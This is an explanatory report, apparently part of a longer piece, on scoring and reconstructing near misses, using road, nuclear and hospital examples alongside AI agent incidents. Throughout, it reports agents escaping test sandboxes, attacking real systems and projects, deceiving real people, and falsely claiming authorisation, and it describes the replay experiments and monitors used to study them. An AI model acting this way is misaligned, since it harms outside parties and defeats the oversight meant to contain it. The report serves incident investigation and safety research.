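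The police tip is better classed as a near miss. The task involved live webpages, and Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so the agent crossed no clear limit. The police found no unauthorised access to their systems. The tip could have harmed an investigation, or someone who happened to match a description. The site's spam handling prevented that harm, but it also hid the event, because people rarely investigate messages in a spam folder.

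The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed with the State Department were equally harmless, but submitting the real form went beyond the model's task, so they fit the US agencies' definition of a control incident. In AISI's cases, too, the users of the open-source project had only a near miss, but the agents had already gone beyond the test's scope and deceived, or tried to deceive, real people. At Epoch, the agents' return to the live site on 23 October was a failure of Trajectory's controls but only a near miss for Epoch's private data.

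Anthropic's August post gives the clearest near misses less attention than the four breaches. Anthropic mentions that automated monitors had found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of" in its internal tests. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software. None of these cases compromised outside systems. The post assesses the four breaches at length but gives no number for these cases in its main text.

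A run with an open connection that the model never tried to misuse is a hazard rather than a near miss. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. It reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs and tried to reach the real domain in only a handful. An investigator would want to count the runs with an open connection, the runs in which a model tried to misuse it, and the runs in which the model succeeded. Without the first two counts, the investigator could not tell how much the outcome depended on the model's behaviour and how much on the defences of whoever it reached.

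Near misses may become easier to count. Anthropic now runs a classifier that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Every correct alert is a near miss noticed and traced to its source automatically, provided the company keeps the alerts and someone examines them.

### Why the counts don't give a rate

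The same behaviour can look common or extremely rare, depending on which records are counted. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's July figure of six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Adding the January run gives seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The rate is so much lower because the wider collection included a huge number of transcripts from tasks in which such a breach was impossible or very unlikely.

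AISI's figure also varies by model. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in 35. These results don't establish a sevenfold difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, and most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained activity. Some prompts also misled agents into thinking that the challenge had no solution within the rules.

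None of these settings closely resembles ordinary use. Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's runs involved models without the usual cyber safeguards, in exercises that asked them to attack something. Trajectory left the model's built-in safeguards on but gave the agents an impossible task and told them not to stop. The October cases come closer, since one involved a researcher at Anthropic using Claude for internal work. But a few examples from inside one company can't show how often customers' agents do the same.

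The number of events that developers disclose is not a sound basis for ranking them, because it depends partly on how thoroughly they search. Anthropic's published total of breaches rose from three to four because staff came across transcripts that the July search had left out, and a company that had never searched would have had nothing to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the* argues that almost no other developer could run a search as large as Anthropic's later one. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the organisations that ran the agents. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when they happened, but it can't search records that a company didn't keep.

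To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a developer would need to randomly sample customers' sessions, apply the same definition to each, and publish how many sessions it read and how many events it found. The sample would have to be large. If one session in a million contained a breach, the developer would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one. Near misses are probably more common, so they would need a smaller sample, but many customers would have good reason to object to a company reading their sessions.

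## Reconstruction and replay: how close it came and why

A log or transcript can show that a car passed a stopped school bus or that an AI agent reached a stranger's computer. Investigators still have to work out how close the event came to causing harm and what caused it. They need the first to judge how urgent the event is and the second to know what to repair. The two have to be assessed separately, because a minor slip can bring two trains within a second of a collision, and a serious design flaw may come to light when it could hardly have hurt anyone.

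### Time and distance

On a road, a common measure of closeness is time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other. If a driverless car is 20 metres from a stopped van and moving towards it at 10 metres per second, they will collide in

20 / 10 = 2 seconds

unless something changes. An analyst can calculate this repeatedly from a car's sensor data, take the lowest value as the score for the event, and rank thousands of events without watching any video.

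Events with the same score can differ in danger, though. A car 40 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second is also two seconds from a collision. If both cars start braking after one second, the slower car has 10 metres left and must slow by 10² / (2 × 10) = 5 metres per second every second to stop in time, which is hard braking. The faster car has 20 metres left and must slow by 20² / (2 × 20) = 10 metres per second every second, which is more than most cars can achieve. The measure also assumes that both road users keep their speed and direction, so it gives no value for a car that was going to miss a child by half a metre.

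The same arithmetic works for the level crossings on the Cambrian line. If someone could see a train from 100 metres away (an invented distance), they would have 12 seconds to get clear of a train at 30 km/h, but only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h. An investigator can calculate the lost time even if nobody was at the crossing.

Time is a less reliable measure of how close a near miss came when several people could still have caught the error. Refusing a wrong order ten minutes before the patient was due to receive the drug is not necessarily a closer call than refusing it two hours before, because a nurse may still have had to check the dose. In such cases, closeness depends on how likely the remaining barriers were to fail.

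### The chance of harm, given the event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely an event was to lead to reactor core damage, under a programme it set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event or fault with an estimated probability of core damage of at least one in a million. At one in 10,000 it is an important precursor, and at one in 1,000 it is a significant one, which the NRC reports to Congress. For events such as an emergency shutdown, the minimum can be higher than one in a million, so that routine shutdowns don't count.

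The analysts treat whatever failed during an event as having failed, and ask how likely it was that the remaining barriers would fail too. Suppose that a hospital's AI agent drafts a tenfold dose, that pharmacists miss 10% of such orders, and that nurses miss 5% of those that get past the pharmacist. The pharmacist refuses the order. The chance that it would have reached the patient was

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

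or one in 200. If the pharmacist had missed the order and the nurse had caught it, only the nurse's check would have been left, and the chance would have been 0.05. That event came ten times closer to harm, although a form that records only "wrong dose, not given" would make the two look identical. Both figures are for a single order, and a fault that keeps repeating gives the barriers many more chances to fail.

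Multiplying the two chances assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the pharmacist and the nurse both read the dose from the same misleading screen, the nurse might miss half of the orders that the pharmacist missed. The chance of harm is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times the first estimate. The NRC learns from events how equipment fails together and how operators recover, and uses this to improve its risk models of nuclear plants.

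The NRC also scores faults that never led to an event, by calculating how much they raised the chance of core damage while they lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed backup pump raises the rate of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 a year, and nobody notices for three months. The chance of core damage over that period rises by 0.00004 × 0.25 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, so the fault is a precursor even though the plant never needed the pump. This method is useful for scoring silent failures because the estimate rises each week the fault goes unnoticed. The NRC's precursors therefore include hazards as well as near misses.

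Few events need a full analysis. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and an initial screening removed 141 of them. The analysts consider every fault present at the time, including equipment out of service for routine maintenance, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

Estimates of this kind can correct the impression that a good outcome was inevitable. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of its safety equipment, but workers improvised and the core was undamaged. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that the warehouse wasn't required to stock the spare parts the workers used, and that the workers had little time to correct a mistake. In 1982 the NRC estimated that another fire that disabled as much equipment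 would have a 39% chance of leading to core damage.

Hospitals rarely have a risk model of their ordering software, and the controls around AI agents are too new to have long-run failure rates. An organisation that has to guess should give a range. If pharmacists miss between 5% and 30% of such orders, and nurses miss between 2% and 50% of the orders that pharmacists miss, the chance of harm lies between 0.1% and 15%. That range is too wide to rank events by, but the hospital can use it to see which checks it needs to measure.

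### What would have followed without the recovery

When a person takes over from a machine, a counterfactual simulation can estimate what the machine would have done if they hadn't. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to Waymo's self-driving cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020.

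For each takeover, Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the operator intervened, and simulated the next few seconds. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else. An overlap didn't prove there would have been a collision, because the recorded road users couldn't react to the simulated car. For example, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator kept going, the driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so the simulation would show that driver hitting the Waymo car. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded behaviour with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

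The company counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies over 29,000 takeovers. An analyst who counted every takeover as a near miss would have overcounted by a factor of about a thousand.

The simulated contacts also differed in kind from the actual ones. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 actually happened, and in eight of those another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo car. Of the 15 contacts at an angle, such as when a car turns across another's path, 14 occurred only in simulation. Operators could probably prevent many angled collisions by taking over, but could do little about a driver approaching from behind. Five of the eight most severe contacts, those in which an airbag did or would have inflated, were simulated, so a record of actual collisions alone would not have included them.

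Nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake by another road user. Most of the simulated ones were therefore probably human near misses, in which Waymo's software would have failed to prevent the contact if the operator had not intervened.

Waymo simulated each event with the software version the car was running that day. A newer version would have made the results look better, because engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve it. An investigator needs the old version to find out how close an event came to harm, and the new version to find out whether a repair works.

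The weakest part of the method is the model of other people. Waymo used a single reaction for each situation because a range of reactions would have been harder to calculate and explain. If the driver behind would have braked too late in 30 of 100 similar takeovers, a model with one typical reaction might predict no contacts instead of 30. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checked its simulator against real driving on a closed course, for example in hard braking, which can confirm how the car moves but not how a distracted driver nearby would react to it.

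### Running an AI agent again

To replay an event, an investigator chooses a point in the transcript and gives the same version of the model everything it had received and written up to then. The model continues from there, while another program supplies plausible results for its actions. After many runs, the investigator counts how often each outcome occurred.

Anthropic did this for its September assessment of the breaches by Claude models. In one breach, an internal research model was working on a practice target that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, concluded that the internet it had reached was a sealed copy, and broke into another organisation's system. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

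Anthropic restored the transcript at that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the runs and was still going when the rest ended. Someone who had read only the original transcript might have thought the model would reliably stop once it recognised a real company.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of the runs would have stopped within 120 actions, because 0.945¹² ≈ 0.5. But if a run that ignores the first warning tends to ignore the next one too, that run could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is more likely.

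The number of replays limits how precise such a figure can be. If 11 of 200 replays stopped, the observed rate would be 5.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Investigators could learn almost nothing from a single replay that went well.

Replay can also show whether the dangerous behavior was a fluke. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the case AISI discovered in July, in which an open-source maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

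However, investigators can't replay the maintainer's decision. The 83% is the chance that the agent would try again from that point, and the chance of harm also depends on how often a maintainer would approve the code. If maintainers approved one such proposal in 20, the combined chance would be 0.83 × 0.05, or about 4%. If they approved half, it would be over 40%. Investigators would have to estimate the approval rate another way, perhaps by asking maintainers who have agreed to take part to review a mix of good and bad proposals.

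### Preserving the evidence and rebuilding the sequence

Suppose the hospital's AI agent drafts a tenfold dose overnight and the pharmacist refuses it. Investigators should first copy the records, before anyone restarts the software or corrects its data. Staff on the Cambrian line deleted the suspect database while trying to restore the service, so investigators could never confirm what had been in it.

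Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and the organisations using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and that they give investigators access to the system. For the hospital, that would mean keeping these records:

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| The full transcript, with the agent's reasoning and every action it proposed, including blocked ones | Where the agent went wrong |
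| The exact version of the model, its settings and its standing instructions | Whether a replay is running the same system |
| The version of the surrounding software that passes information to and from the model | Whether the agent received all the information it needed |
| The dose table and patient data as they were that night | Whether the agent was working from wrong data |
| The agent's permissions | What else it could have done |
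| The pharmacy system's own log | Whether the agent's record is accurate |
| Approvals, changes and messages by staff | What stopped the order |

As well as securing the vendor's logs, the hospital's contract should require the vendor to keep that version of the model in working order.

The investigator then needs to align the two systems' clocks. The agent's log might show the draft at 02:14:10, while the pharmacy's log shows the refusal at 02:13:50, 20 seconds before the draft. To correct this, the investigator looks for an event that both systems recorded, such as the automatic transfer of another order. If the pharmacy's clock was 45 seconds behind the agent's at that transfer, the refusal came at 02:14:35 on the agent's clock. Another shared event several hours later would show whether the difference is constant.

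Once the times are corrected, the investigator can build a single timeline of what the agent did, what each person could see, and what they did next. Records seldom explain why the pharmacist doubted the order, so someone should ask her that day. If she doubted it because she happened to have met the patient the previous afternoon, catching the error depended on luck, but the hospital can have more confidence in the check if the dose would have looked wrong to any pharmacist.

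*A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (Jabin, 2026) describes a method that combines written reports with interviews. Analysts place each event within the clinical workflow, for example at referral, data entry or the transfer of information, to see where the problem arose, how it spread and where someone could have caught it. They also classify the event under several schemes, because the standard international classification for patient safety doesn't adequately cover problems such as software configuration or systems that fail to exchange data. They then look for themes that none of the schemes cover, and use the findings to develop preventive measures.

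Jabin developed the method from earlier studies of medical imaging, electronic prescribing and software updates, but doesn't test in the article whether it finds more causes than a simpler method. The method depends on somebody noticing the event, and Jabin leaves out reports with too little detail to analyse. It is therefore better suited to explaining known near misses than to finding unnoticed ones.

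### Changing one thing at a time

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool that is unavailable or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

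One event can involve all of these. The agent may have read a figure in micrograms as milligrams (a cognitive error) because the dose table left out the units (a contextual factor), and it may have had standing instructions to fill in missing details without asking (a system factor). The investigator can test these explanations by replaying the event, first with the units restored, then with the units missing again and the instructions changed. If only restoring the units changes the outcome, the hospital should fix the table first.

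Anthropic's replays of two incidents show how informative such changes can be. The investigators changed the evidence in the transcript in some replays and added sentences to the start of the model's reasoning in others.

| Model | Change | Outcome of the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | 5.5% stopped |
| | Real company's name replaced with a fictional one | 0% stopped |
| | Reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% stopped |
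| | Reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 100% stopped |
| | Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% acted against the real company |
| | Record added showing a long-established business | 67% acted against it |
| | Notice added that access is not permitted | 23% acted against it |
| | Operator's message added that access is prohibited | 0% acted against it |

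Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence of that had little effect, but it did respond to evidence that it lacked permission. A developer who assumed that both models had made the same mistake might have added reminders that the internet was real, which would have done little to change Opus 4.7's behavior.

The neutral sentence, included as a control, raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, perhaps by chance or because any interruption makes the model reconsider. The effect of stating that the target is real should therefore be measured against 14%, and the difference is still very large.

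Investigators can also replay a recorded event against a barrier that was missing at the time. Anthropic did this with a classifier from one of its products, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 in its incident and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal model. These percentages don't measure the chance of preventing the harm, because blocking one essential step can end an attack, but Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action another way.

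### Testing the agent's own explanation

An agent's transcript often contains a reason for what the agent did, but that reason may not be the cause. Anthropic came close to treating it as the cause in July. Its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so the company attributed the breaches mainly to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong.

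Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems by showing fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

A better test was to change the supposed cause. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. When the model was about to commit to publishing a malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. The stated belief did have some effect, since the model abandoned its original plan in every run when a message stated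 unambiguously that the host was real. In 22% of those runs, though, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

A model's confessions need the same scrutiny. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had no permission. The second question hinted at the right answer, so the admission doesn't prove that the model already knew it wasn't authorised.

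The hospital could run a simpler test of the agent's stated reason for a dose. If the agent wrote that it chose 50 milligrams because the patient weighs 80 kilograms, the investigator can change the weight to 40 kilograms and replay the order. If the agent still chooses 50 milligrams, the weight doesn't explain the dose.

### Design and organisational causes

Replays can show which change would have stopped the agent, but not why nobody had made it earlier. For that, investigators need a method that covers the people and organisations around the machine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one such method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

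Investigators using CAST first state the harm and the limits that should have prevented it. They then diagram who or what controls what, from the machine up to managers and regulators, and what information each controller gets back. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable with the information available. Before recommending repairs, they also look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.

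For the Cambrian line, such a diagram would show that the signallers' check depended on the program it was meant to check, and that the program's developers had no clear way to learn that the check should be separate from the program.

Anthropic's assessment contains much of the material for a similar diagram. The outside company's test environment had an open internet connection. In the January breach, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target and tried to end the task, but couldn't because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. It tried seven more times before the session ended. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's incident with a clear way to give up, the model gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. A working exit might therefore have prevented that breach even with the internet connection open.

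Decisions about testing and training lie further up the causal chain. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. While training Mythos 5, it also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, because it was unsure of their quality, weak signs suggested that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

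These findings come from the company whose decisions are in question. It found no single root cause, and CAST doesn't require one. But a CAST diagram can always grow, and a small hospital can't spend months on every refused order. The analysis makes most sense for events that came very close to serious harm or that share a cause with many others.

### Where replays go wrong

When a replay simulates the outside world, errors in the simulation can affect the results. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model made up the results of each action, and an AI grader classified most of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between replays more than the rates themselves, because a grader that is too strict should affect both sides of a comparison. The starting point also matters, because a replay that begins after an agent has spent hours breaking into systems includes all that activity,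 which may make the agent more likely to continue. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity came after it.

Replaying an event with a different model can't show how lucky the original outcome was, so nobody can find that out if the vendor has withdrawn the original version. From the point where the internal model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays, and most of the other models Anthropic tested never did. These results may help a customer choose a model, but they don't show how likely the internal model was to stop.

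Sometimes records exist but outsiders can't see them. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested of its July incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript later that month, so others can check its reading of that case, but rerunning the case also requires access to the model.

The hardest problem to correct is that the system may recognise a replay as a test. In Anthropic's experiments, models seemed to behave worse when they did so, although the usual worry is that they will behave better. The company built simulated exercises resembling the incidents and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, so the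 results may overstate how often the models would act this way against a real target.

The size of the error depends on how often the agent recognises the test. Suppose an agent would stop in 40% of real cases but never stops when it thinks the situation is fake. If it recognises half of the replays as tests, it will stop in only 20% of them, and harm will seem to have been more likely than it was. An investigator can exclude the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.
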